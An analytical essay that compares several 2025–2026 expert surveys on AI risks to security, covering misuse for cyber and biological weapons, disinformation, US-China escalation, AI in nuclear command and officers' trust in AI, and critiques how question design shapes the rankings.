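These respondents regard at least one use of AI as about as serious a danger as a Taiwan crisis. It is unclear how much of that rating is due to AI, because respondents rated a single item that combined a cyberattack, AI and critical infrastructure, and a cyberattack on the United States was already in the top tier a year earlier. CFR could have measured what AI adds by listing the same attack twice, with and without the words "AI-enabled", and comparing the ratings.

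AI's other possible harms were not on the list. Stares explains that the survey leaves out broad trends, such as global warming and technological developments, because their effect over twelve months is too hard to judge. Loss of control over an AI system is not a conflict between two named parties, and an AI system that made a Taiwan crisis worse would count under Taiwan. Respondents could write in other concerns, and CFR lists six that several people proposed, all of them regional clashes, from the Arctic to the western Balkans. This is only slight evidence that AI was not among respondents' main concerns, because people who have just rated twenty-odd wars will tend to think of another war.

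### Fifth, eighth and thirtieth

The World Economic Forum's survey lists AI as a separate risk. The Forum collected 1,564 responses from 12 August to 22 September 2025 and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and any completed in under two minutes. Respondents come from the Forum's network, so many are business people and only some have a background in security. They represent IR scholars and security practitioners poorly. But the Forum asked them to assess the same 33 risks over several time horizons, which makes its survey the best available test of how much the time horizon affects the answers.

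| Risk | 2026 | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like) | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| State-based armed conflict | 2 | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extreme weather events | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Infectious diseases | 26 | 27 | Below 10 |

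As a risk over the next two years, AI ranks below war, extreme weather and infectious diseases. Over the next ten years, it ranks above war and infectious diseases, and only disinformation and three environmental risks rank higher. AI rises more places between the two periods than any other risk on the list. A journalist could accurately cite this survey as showing that experts consider AI one of the least serious global risks or one of the most serious, depending on the period.

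A change in rank can overstate a change in perceived severity, because a risk also climbs when others fall. Geoeconomic confrontation drops 18 places between the two time horizons, which alone moves many other risks up by one. But it is the only risk whose severity score respondents expect to improve. AI's score worsens more than almost any other, so most of its climb reflects respondents rating it as more severe.

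The Forum offers two explanations for thirtieth place. Respondents may see AI's harms as still distant, or they may count them as part of other risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. Both are plausible, but only the first explains why AI ranks higher in the ten-year list. A respondent who counts AI-generated propaganda as disinformation for 2028 would surely do the same for 2036, which would lower AI's rank in both lists. Answers to the Forum's question about the general outlook for technology also support the first explanation. Thirty-two percent of respondents expected a calm or stable outlook over two years, and 18 percent expected one over ten.

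AI ranks eighth for 2026 but thirtieth over two years because the Forum asked a different kind of question for 2026. Each person chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and the Forum counted the choices. For the longer periods, people scored every risk from one to seven for severity, and the Forum averaged the scores. About 4 percent, or some 50 people, chose AI for 2026. A small group with a strong opinion can put a risk high in a count like that, but an average gives equal weight to the scores of the other 96 percent. AI's eighth place could also change easily, since only about two percentage points, or 26 people, separate eighth from seventeenth.

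The report also compares respondents by employer. Like respondents overall, those in government worried about geoeconomic confrontation and disinformation over the next two years, and they were especially concerned about an economic downturn. Over ten years they ranked the concentration of strategic resources and technologies tenth, a risk that overlaps with the question of who controls advanced AI. Academics were the only group to keep war between states in their ten-year top ten, also in tenth place. The Forum's academics work in every field, so their ranking is weak evidence of what IR scholars in particular think.

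### How the list of options changes the rank

Two Atlantic Council surveys give an unusually clear example of how the options offered can affect the answers. In 2022 the Council asked who would use a nuclear weapon within ten years, and 3 percent of respondents chose "other state or a non-state actor". In 2023 it listed terrorist groups by name, and 20 percent chose them. Aylward and colleagues accept that the new option may explain some of the increase. The Hamas attacks on Israel, a month before the 2023 survey, may also have contributed. The two figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how much fear of nuclear terrorism grew.

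AI's ranking is especially open to this effect because much of the harm AI does comes from making other threats worse. The Forum lists several of those threats separately, including disinformation, cyber insecurity and armed conflict. Respondents could choose only one entry, so people with similar worries were split among several. For 2026, 7 percent chose disinformation, 4 percent AI and 3 percent cyber insecurity. If the Forum had offered a single entry called "AI and digital threats" and all of those people had chosen it, it would have had 14 percent, level with armed conflict in second place. That is an upper limit, since plenty of disinformation and hacking involves no AI, but it shows how much AI's eighth place depends on how the Forum divided the categories.

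Severity scores don't split in this way, because a respondent can give both AI and disinformation a seven. But the number of other threats on the list still affects AI's rank. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems take the top three places in the ten-year ranking, and a different pollster might have combined them as "climate and nature". If that single entry came first, AI would rank third without anyone's opinion of AI having changed.

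The same caution applies to trends. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years*, the only technological risk in the ten-year top ten in 2022 was "adverse tech advances", in eighth place. AI now ranks fifth, but this doesn't necessarily show growing alarm about AI, because the current list has separate entries for AI and "frontier technologies", and the latter ranks 25th over ten years. A single entry covering both might have ranked anywhere between fifth and 25th. The comparison with the previous year, in which AI rose from sixth to fifth, is sounder because the World Economic Forum says it kept the concept behind each risk broadly the same.

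## Misuse of AI by hostile states and groups

The World Economic Forum spread digital dangers over several entries in its list. When IST asked respondents to rank the threats that AI poses to US national security, it combined biological and cyber weapons into a single entry, "adversarial misuse", which respondents ranked first.

### The ranking and how IST scored it

Each respondent picked three threats and put them in order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the share who placed each threat in their top three.

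| Threat from AI to US national security | Top-three share |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

The vulnerabilities in the third row are weaknesses in AI systems themselves, which might let an outsider steal or manipulate a model. If every respondent chose three threats, the shares for the whole list add up to 300 percent, so these four threats received about two-thirds of the choices. No other threat reached 39 percent.

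For some other rankings IST gave average scores (three points for first place, two for second, one for third), but for this question it reported the shares, which ignore the order within the top three. That can matter. Suppose ten officials vote like this:

| Officials | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Disinformation | Misuse | Something else |
| 3 | Something else | Something else | Misuse |
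| 2 | Something else | Something else | Something else |

Misuse is on eight of the ten ballots and disinformation is on five, so misuse wins by 80 percent to 50. But the average scores are:

Misuse: (5 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 1.3

Disinformation: (5 × 3) / 10 = 1.5

By this measure disinformation wins, because everyone who chose it put it first.

The same thing is unlikely to have happened in IST's survey. If the people who chose misuse gave it two points on average, those who chose disinformation would have had to give it more than 72 × 2 / 51 ≈ 2.8 points to put it ahead, so nearly all of them would have had to rank it first. The two threats tied at 39 percent, the slow surrender of decisions to AI and vulnerabilities, could more easily have different scores. About 43 people chose each, so each threat's average score across all respondents could be anywhere from 0.39 (if they all ranked it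 third) to 1.17 (if they all ranked it first). Most of those who chose the surrender of decisions may have ranked it first while most of those who chose vulnerabilities ranked them third, or the reverse.

### What the cyber specialists expect

The 42 people who answered IST's cyber questions, most of them cybersecurity experts, rated five ways AI could help an attacker. Fifty-two percent called AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities a critical risk, and 90 percent called it critical or high. Thirty-five percent called AI-amplified social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, a critical risk. The share who chose critical was 25 percent for reconnaissance, 23 percent for novel attack techniques and 10 percent for automated content analysis.

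Ritika Verma, who led the data work, found the last figure the most unexpected. She pointed out that AI is very good at content analysis and that people already use it this way (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But respondents were rating danger, and a tool can be excellent at a task that does little damage. The item's full name, "AI-enabled content analysis for threat automation", is also hard to picture, which may have reduced its votes.

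The specialists worry more about the speed and number of attacks than about their originality. Asked for the top three challenges ahead, 70 percent chose attacks that move faster than defenders can respond, 68 percent a lower barrier to entry for unskilled attackers, and 57 percent the volume of attacks. In written answers, several said that AI will mostly exploit weaknesses that organisations should have fixed long ago. One said the most likely victims are water, rural power and municipal systems, because their operators have little money for security. If that is right, ordinary criminals, as well as the hackers of a major power, may cause the damage.

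Fifty-seven percent expect AI to shift the balance towards attackers. Yet 88 percent expect significant or transformational gains for defence, and 81 percent think AI is very likely to improve every defensive capability on IST's list, from finding and patching flaws to analysing malware. If all 42 panel members answered both questions, at least 45 percent of them expect both a shift towards attackers and large gains for defence.

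These views are compatible. Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to repair a newly discovered flaw in its software, and attackers need 40 days to work out how to exploit it. The hospital finishes ten days before the attackers. If AI cuts the repair to 15 days and the attackers' work to five, the hospital repairs the flaw twice as fast, a large gain for defence, but is exposed for ten days.

A group of experts convened by the US National Academies reached much the same view in 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* reports that they concluded AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack requires. In the longer term it could favour defenders, who might find and repair flaws continuously instead of in occasional rounds. The experts said this later advantage depends on investment, and one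 of them, Paul England, said the main task was to shorten the time between the attackers' advantage and the defenders'. They also warned that AI's cyber capabilities are changing faster than anyone can measure them, so although they agree with IST's panel, both groups' views are informed guesses.

News during the fieldwork may have heightened respondents' concern about misuse. In May 2026 Google reported the first case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that security companies do not yet know about and cannot fix. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* argues that such flaws used to be rare and expensive, and that cheaper ones will help private firms that sell surveillance tools. In Google's 2025 count, these firms had already overtaken governments in exploiting zero-days. Someone who associates misuse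 with hostile states and terrorists could easily overlook a company that sells to both friendly and unfriendly governments.

Officials who run government networks have the same fear as IST's specialists. In April 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, and the research firm Market Connections polled 105 federal decision-makers in IT and cybersecurity. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that they saw faster exploitation of vulnerabilities as the top AI-driven threat. Seventy-nine percent were very or extremely worried that adversaries would use AI to speed up cyberattacks within 12 to 18 months, and 36 percent were confident that their defences could keep pace. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity to these agencies and benefits when they are worried, so the poll adds only a little evidence, but it reached people whom IST's policy contacts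 might have missed.

IST reported the 57 percent figure as an expectation, but press coverage may present it as a description of the present. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, wrote that these respondents said AI "was helping" attackers more than defenders. Among its judgements about the present, the panel was clearest about what AI can do: 92 percent said that today's AI agents can find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent said that they match human experts on specific cyber tasks.

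### Biological and chemical weapons

Only 25 people answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons. Thirteen (52 percent) said AI favours offence, eight of them strongly. Six thought attack and defence were advancing roughly equally, three thought AI favours defence, and three were unsure.

IST's summary of this result says that "only 12 percent think defense keeps pace". This is an undercount, because it includes only the three people who think defence gains more. The six who see a rough balance presumably also think defence keeps pace, which brings the total to 36 percent. The panel still leans towards offence, by 13 to nine, but the summary makes the panel look almost unanimous.

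There was more agreement on timing. Thirty-three percent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapon development, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two to three years. Twelve percent thought it unlikely ever to happen. Mauro quotes Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as saying at IST's launch event that 70 percent see an increase already and 33 percent expect one within two to three years. Those figures are wrong. The 70 percent is the total for both answers, and 33 percent is the share who see an increase already.

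Hopkins's main point still holds despite the mistake. She was surprised by how much the panel agreed, because she hears more doubt from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security specialists may know more about the people who want such weapons, or they may know less about how hard the laboratory work is. The difference could also come from recruitment, since nearly all of IST's respondents had worked on AI policy before and could choose whether to answer this part. Hopkins was comparing a small survey with her own conversations, so the size of the gap can't be determined.

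Sixty-four percent of the panel were very or extremely concerned that AI will worsen the dual-use problem in biology, where the same research can serve medicine or weapons, compared with 41 percent for chemistry. One respondent was more worried about biology because it "replicates and expands". Unlike a chemical weapon, an infectious disease can spread from person to person.

The panel disagrees mainly about what holds attackers back. Most of those who wrote comments accept that AI can already help to design pathogens. Some find this alarming in itself, while others insist that production, storage and delivery are the real obstacles. A third of the panel sees a higher risk today. That share would probably be larger if everyone who accepts that AI can help with design thought this was enough to raise the risk. The alarmed side replies that the technology is moving too fast for today's limits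 to be a good guide to future ones.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list a separate disagreement over whether the main threat is small groups or state programmes large enough to make a weapon. This is connected to the dispute over whether physical production or knowledge is the bottleneck. If it is physical production, the danger comes mainly from states, which have the laboratories and staff, and AI adds a new tool to programmes that governments already try to watch. If it is knowledge, AI helps small groups most, because they lack it. Both disputes therefore depend mainly on how much AI helps with the practical stages as well as with design. Surveys can record opinions on that question, but settling it requires experiments.

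The panel's preferred remedy, using AI for surveillance and early warning of disease outbreaks, makes sense on either view because it helps no matter who made the pathogen, and also if the pathogen arose naturally. When asked which single use of AI would do most to reduce these threats, 36 percent chose this one. Twenty percent chose AI screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and another 20 percent chose faster development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures.

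### Disinformation and leaders' decisions

Just over half of IST's respondents put automated disinformation among their top three threats. In a separate question, 51 percent also rated AI-enabled information operations by adversaries as a high or critical threat to decision-making by national leaders. Although the percentages match, the first question was about disinformation in general, which may be aimed at voters, soldiers or anyone else, while the second was about information that reaches national leaders.

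On that second question, 17 percent chose "critical", about three in ten saw a moderate threat, 8 percent chose "low" and 10 percent were uncertain. By comparison, 90 percent of the cyber panel rated the exploitation of vulnerabilities critical or high. The respondents and scales differ, but the wider group seems worried about leaders being deceived without being sure that it will happen.

IST then asked which kinds of information operation would be most dangerous. Sixty percent of respondents gave a top-three ranking to AI systems that create influence campaigns and adapt them faster than anyone can counter them. Fifty-five percent did the same for fake intelligence products, such as a forged assessment that sways policy during a crisis. The third leading concern was that intelligence agencies would lose confidence in intercepted communications and imagery. The three had similar average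 scores, so their order means little, especially because IST did not shuffle the options.

The loss of confidence is the easiest of these to underrate, because it can do harm without deceiving anyone. If a satellite photographs a real missile unit leaving its base, analysts who have spent the previous month exposing fakes may need two days to convince themselves that the picture is genuine, giving leaders two days less warning. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, warned that the image tool Google briefly offered in July 2026 could produce convincing images of a missile base on alert or a bomb crater in a war zone.

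Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that an April 2026 investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) provides direct evidence of the mechanism behind all these concerns. DFRLab examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. The archive held 37 English-language items from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also got one widely available model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word.

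This is good evidence that propaganda gets into training data, but much weaker evidence for what the respondents feared. A model that can repeat an article when an investigator prompts it has not necessarily misled an ordinary user, let alone a president. Contaminated training data is also a different problem from a forged intelligence report or a campaign that rewrites itself every hour.

The respondents were much less troubled by what AI can extract from public information. Eighty-seven percent agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, for example by combining many harmless facts. But only 6 percent ranked this among their top three threats, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST calls this a mismatch and suggests that a lack of technical expertise may be part of the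 cause. The two answers may be consistent, though, because someone can be certain that AI can do this and still think three other threats are worse. Intelligence officers may even regard it as useful, since their own agencies can do it too. The press release also describes the respondents as nearly unanimous that AI can infer *classified* information, which is a stronger claim than the one they agreed to.

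More than 80 percent of the ML researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 also had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading misinformation, according to Gizmodo. However, they rated each danger separately and did not have to choose between them.

### Does misuse really belong in first place?

The first reason to doubt the headline is that IST combined biological and cyber weapons under misuse, which about 80 respondents chose. If IST had listed the two separately and each of these respondents had picked only the one that worried them more, an even split would have given each weapon 40 votes, or 36 percent. Both would then have ranked below every other threat in the table, and disinformation would have come first with 57 votes.

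One of the weapons would have needed 57 of the 80 votes to tie with disinformation. If support had been evenly divided between the two weapons, 34 people would have had to use two of their three choices on them for both to reach that total. Either is possible, and people who chose both weapons would also have dropped something else from their ballots, perhaps disinformation. The published ranking therefore does not show whether officials fear AI-enabled bioweapons more than AI-enabled propaganda.

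The word "adversarial" is also ambiguous, since it can cover both a terrorist with a pathogen and a rival army with better drones, which are very different threats. After the ranking, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report respondents' concern that adversaries' AI could erode US technological superiority, then describe Russia reportedly trading combat data for Chinese AI capacity. IST's examples pointed respondents towards biological and cyber weapons, but some may have chosen this option with China's armed forces in mind.

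However, a different division of the list could have made misuse look like an even greater concern. IST counted disinformation separately, and since 72 and 51 add up to 123, at least 23 percent of respondents chose both. At least 72 percent, and possibly all of them, would have chosen a combined entry for harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Many of the vulnerabilities in AI systems also matter chiefly because someone hostile might exploit them. So the respondents' broad judgement that the worst near-term danger is what hostile people will do with AI holds up under almost any set of categories, though the narrower claim about biological and cyber weapons depends on the categories IST chose.

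The project's origins also count in the ranking's favour. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the only harm named in the list of topics is a catastrophic loss of control, which is the sponsor's main concern. If that framing had influenced the answers, it should have pushed respondents away from misuse. (A more dramatic entry than the gradual ceding of agency might have drawn more votes or fewer.)

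The specialist panels also give some support. Nearly all the cyber specialists see a serious risk in their field, and most of the biological and chemical specialists expect one within three years, so specialists take both halves of the bundle seriously. Respondents to CFR's survey of possible conflicts, a separate and larger group, put an AI-enabled cyberattack in their top tier. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the MIT and Queensland panel placed AI with dangerous capabilities among the five risks most likely to turn catastrophic. Such capabilities could, however, do harm with or without a human attacker.

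But IST's specialists never compared their own subject with the others. A cyber expert who calls AI-assisted hacking critical might say the same of disinformation, and people tend to find their own field alarming. The specialists were also part of the main sample, so their views are already counted in the 72 percent. At most 67 people took the cyber part, the biological and chemical part, or both. If all of them ranked misuse in their top three, only 13 of the other 44 respondents (30 percent) did. That is an extreme case, and IST could easily rule it out by publishing the ranking separately for people who took neither part. Outside researchers, whom IST has invited to analyse the data, could start with this comparison.

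## War and escalation between states

AI could help start a war that neither side wants, even if no one misuses it to do harm. Many of IST's and CFR's questions about conflict concern that possibility. IST put its military questions to all respondents and its nuclear questions to the optional panel of 42, mostly defence and weapons specialists.

### Five paths from AI to war

One way AI could escalate a conflict is by speeding up military decisions. If China's AI can pick targets and propose strikes within seconds, American commanders will want AI that responds as quickly. Officers on both sides may then approve moves they have had no time to think through, and a clash can grow before any political leader hears of it.

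False or misread warnings could also lead to war. An AI system might mistake a missile test for an attack, or it might correctly report that missiles have left their base and leaders might wrongly conclude that a launch is coming. In either case, leaders may decide to strike first.

Autonomous weapons could start a fight that nobody ordered. Suppose an unmanned boat misidentifies another country's patrol vessel and sinks it. That country's government cannot tell whether the attack was deliberate or a malfunction, so it retaliates.

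AI-assisted cyberattacks create a similar doubt. A state that finds hackers in its early-warning network doesn't know whether they are spying or preparing to disable the network before an attack, and it may act while the network still works.

Competitive pressure makes all of these more likely, because each side cuts its own testing short for fear that the other will field AI first. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

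IST and CFR cover these paths unevenly.

| Path | Nearest item in IST's survey | Nearest item in CFR's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decision cycles that exceed human command capacity | No separate option |
| False or misread warnings | Erroneous or ambiguous warning (nuclear part) | Misinterpretation of AI-generated signals in a crisis |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal systems that act without human authorization | Autonomous weapons without adequate human control |
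| Cyberattack | Separate cyber part | AI-accelerated intelligence and cyberattack |
| Competitive pressure | Arms race over AI in nuclear command (nuclear part) | Competitive pressure that produces reckless deployment |

### Why speed came first

IST asked respondents to rank their top three concerns about AI in the military. Sixty-two percent included decision cycles too fast for human command, which also had the highest average score. Lethal systems that act without human authorization came second, and adversaries' AI eroding US technological superiority came third. No respondent selected the option of having no concerns.

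The list also included AI failures that set off unintended escalation. Of the five concerns that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss, this is the only one that mentions escalation, and it scored lower than the top three. Respondents may still have worried about escalation, because the list mixed causes with results. Some officials may have chosen speed because they think fast decisions could start an accidental war, and others because they fear losing a battle if a headquarters can't follow its own AI. The 62 percent who chose speed includes both groups, so it doesn't show how many respondents think fast decisions could cause a war.

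The first and third concerns also conflict, in an example of Jervis's security dilemma. The obvious way to stop an adversary's AI from eroding the American lead is to field American AI sooner and let it act faster, which makes it harder for commanders to keep up.

### The United States and China

A majority of IST's respondents (54 percent) said that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent said that it would reduce the risk and 27 percent were uncertain. The remaining 12 percent chose "other", and most of them said that the effect depends on how countries use AI, which of them is ahead and how the balance between them changes.

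However, the four shares add up to 100 percent, so almost nobody can have answered that AI would make no difference, and the form may not have offered that answer. If it didn't, an official who thinks war between the two countries depends on Taiwan rather than AI would have had to choose something else. IST did offer "no significant change" when it asked how AI will reshape conflict in general, and 15 percent chose it.

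On that general question, the largest group, 32 percent, was unsure. Twenty-three percent expected new conflict between great powers, and 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues emphasise that no view had a majority, but the two groups that expected more conflict, though they differed on what kind, add up to 42 percent, more than the share who were unsure.

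It may seem odd that 54 percent see a higher risk of escalation with China while only 23 percent expect new great-power conflict. The two answers are compatible. Suppose a respondent thinks that AI will raise the chance of a US-China war from 1 percent a year to 2 percent. The chance of at least one war in ten years is then:

Without AI: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent

With AI: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

A respondent could believe both that AI greatly increases the risk of war and that the most likely outcome is no war. IST did not ask how large the increase would be, so the 54 percent may include people who expect a slight rise as well as people who expect a war.

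### What CFR asked, and what it published

CFR did offer respondents a neutral answer. It asked whether the current trajectory of AI development makes US-China relations more or less stable over the next decade, on a five-point scale with "neither more nor less stable" in the middle. It used a similar scale to ask whether AI in military systems makes great-power conflict more or less likely by 2035.

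Brandt and Segal write that respondents think military AI makes great-power conflict more likely, but in their text they give no percentage for this and no result for US-China stability. Readers of the text therefore can't tell whether CFR's respondents are more worried than IST's. Even with the figures, the comparison would be loose, because someone could expect a quarrel over chip exports to make US-China relations less stable without raising the risk of escalation.

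CFR also asked respondents to rank the four sources of escalation in the table above. The question assumed that AI creates some escalation risk, because respondents could not answer that none of the four worried them. Brandt and Segal mention loss of control of autonomous systems, accelerated cyberattacks and rushed decisions that lead to mistakes, but they do not say which source ranked first. They list these in the order of the questionnaire, so the order does not indicate the ranking.

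The questionnaire did not list rushed decisions as an option either. The nearest options were misread signals and reckless deployment, which differ in how much time there is to avoid the mistake. A president has minutes to interpret a signal, while a ministry that deploys an untested weapon may have had years to test it. It matters which problem respondents had in mind, because a treaty on testing standards would help prevent reckless deployment but do much less about misread signals.

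CFR published clearer figures on how a conflict would affect AI. Fifty-three percent of respondents said a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI in fewer hands, and the same share said it would fragment AI governance. Brandt and Segal found the first result somewhat unexpected because the two countries already compete so hard. They suggest that a conflict might lead both governments to invest more and guard their advances more closely.

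Combined with the view that military AI makes conflict more likely, these answers suggest a vicious circle in which AI makes a crisis more likely, the crisis makes governments more secretive, and the rules that might have prevented the next crisis become harder to agree on. But CFR didn't ask about such a circle, and many respondents may accept only part of it.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to use nuclear weapons. IST asked its nuclear panel about adding current and near-term AI to these systems. Half thought the risks outweigh the benefits, including 29 percent who thought they clearly do. Twenty-one percent were positive, and 29 percent were neutral or had mixed views. The panel had 42 members, though they may not all have answered this question.

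These answers depend on which part of NC3 people had in mind. AI could protect the network from hackers, compare radar and satellite data, or advise a president on how to respond to an attack. When IST asked about separate functions, the panel trusted current AI only with protective ones and had very little trust in it for command authority. Two people could therefore agree about every use of AI and still give opposite answers to the general question if one was thinking of network security and the other of launch orders.

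In their written answers, several panelists also distinguished between types of AI. They might come to trust a program that follows fixed rules, because an engineer can trace how it reached its result, but they said they could not trust a language model in the same way. One complained that language models don't produce answers from evidence, "so you have to check EVERYTHING they put out". There would be no time for such checks during a suspected missile attack.

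When the panel ranked the risks of AI to nuclear weapons systems, 62 percent put errors by AI in their top three, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure, which means relying too much on an automated system when there is little time to think. Fifty-two percent chose limited transparency. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the item about errors inconsistently, as erroneous or ambiguous "strategic warning" in one place and "recommendations" in another. Falsely reporting to a president that missiles are coming is a different error from wrongly advising him to fire, and the safeguards differ, so the exact wording on the questionnaire would be useful.

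Errors and automation bias are most dangerous in combination. Suppose an AI warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is:

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9 percent

About ten alarms in 11 would be false. But the duty officer has seen the system give the right answer on 9,999 days out of 10,000, so he will be tempted to believe it when it raises an alarm, which is when he should doubt it most. A more accurate system would make that temptation stronger. He would need a second source of information that does not depend on the same AI, and enough time to consult it.

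A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use, which almost all of IST's respondents support, would not prevent the false-alarm scenario that several members of the nuclear panel described, because a human does decide in that scenario. Shanahan and Reiner point out in their foreword that policy still keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but AI is entering the sensing, warning and decision-support systems those decisions depend on.

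These respondents most fear accidental nuclear use caused by an AI error, a misinterpretation or false data that someone has fed into the system. IST drew this finding from optional written answers and gives no percentage for it. Seventy-two percent of the panel were at least moderately concerned that AI in NC3 will intensify an arms race, and almost none thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

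The survey questions may partly explain the emphasis on accidents. People asked about AI-related risks to nuclear weapons systems will probably think of ways those systems could fail. But a war could also start deliberately. If AI helped one country find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might fear losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack and decide to use it first. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets. CFR's option on AI-accelerated intelligence might cover this danger, but it also includes cyberattacks, so a vote for it could reflect either concern.

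Some members of IST's panel wrote about the related danger that a weaker nuclear state might build a "dead hand", a system that launches missiles automatically once its data indicate that an attack has destroyed the country's leadership. It appeals most to a government that doubts it could survive a first strike, and it removes the last person who might recognise a false alarm. None of the governments most likely to want one had officials in IST's sample.

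The panel was less clear about how AI will affect deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening severe retaliation. Seventy-six percent expect AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 percent expect no significant change. The effect could be good or bad, and the written answers disagree about whether AI will strengthen deterrence and whether it will make countries rely less on nuclear weapons. The 76 percent measures how important respondents think AI will be, so it is not evidence of pessimism.

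### How officers treat advice from AI

People who worry about automation bias assume that soldiers under pressure will accept a machine's output. A few experiments have tested parts of that assumption.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports on an October 2023 experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in each from one to five. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including how precise the technology was, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and which other country had adopted it. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one raised or lowered trust.

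The officers were cautious about AI, but they did not reject it. Lushenko converted their ratings to a scale from zero to one, with 0.5 as neutral. Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. It was 0.59 for moderate precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Civilian deaths had a far larger effect, with the highest death toll reducing trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, to 0.47. That drop is more than a full step on the original five-point scale. International regulation raised trust by 0.09.

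The officers' trust did not depend on whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted the technology. The public seems to react differently. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent were in favour, but opinions changed once people imagined another country working on them. Officers may still feel competitive pressure, since Gallup asked whether the country should develop such weapons, while Lushenko asked whether officers would trust them. An officer may want a drone because China has one and still think it unreliable.

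Lushenko's results are weak evidence about strategic decisions and crisis escalation, although he presents them as evidence about both. In every scenario the war has already started and the army uses the technology in the field. No officer had to judge an AI system's warning that an enemy was about to attack. Lushenko argues that officers probably weigh the same factors at every level of war, and he cites a study of senior British officers whose attitudes depended on largely the same factors. He suggests that anyone who disagrees repeat the experiment with strategic scenarios. He also acknowledges that a questionnaire can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

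The experiment is easy to count twice because Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), which two outlets published, appears to summarise the same data. In the Modern War Institute's version, he notes that earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers mostly described their attitudes without testing what changes them.

Officers' behaviour may also differ from what they say about trust. Defense One (2026) covers an experiment that comes closer to measuring behaviour. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did a hypothetical target identification exercise with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. They studied automation bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means distrusting an automated system too soon and causing accidents as a result.

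The cadet researchers hypothesized that the pressure of battle makes soldiers more willing to accept faulty advice from AI. Lushenko cites some evidence for the opposite view, a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Both could be right, because the soldiers in that study had a human alternative. A duty officer with ten minutes and an AI assessment may not have one, so his situation is closer to the one the cadet researchers had in mind.

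Training may not solve the problem quickly. An earlier experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries tested the theory that people who know least about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more take a more balanced view. If the theory is right, officers who have just finished an introductory course would be the most likely to trust AI too much. Many of IST's respondents want the military to build an AI-literate workforce, which would have to get past this stage of overtrust.

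### Where AI could make war less likely

Few of IST's respondents expect AI to reduce the overall risk of escalation with China, but many can name uses that would help. In the nuclear panel, 59 percent supported using AI to improve treaty verification. When IST asked for the most significant positive outcome of AI in the nuclear field, most written answers also concerned verification and monitoring. One respondent hoped better global monitoring would help countries ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

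Governments are more willing to accept limits on their weapons when they expect to catch a rival who cheats. AI could help by searching satellite images for new missile silos, or by picking out a small underground nuclear test from thousands of minor earthquakes. But the accused country has to find the result credible. If an American system reports a violation in China and Chinese experts can't examine how it reached that conclusion, the accusation may cause the kind of dispute the treaty was supposed to prevent. The panel's preference for traceable systems over language models applies as much here as to nuclear warning.

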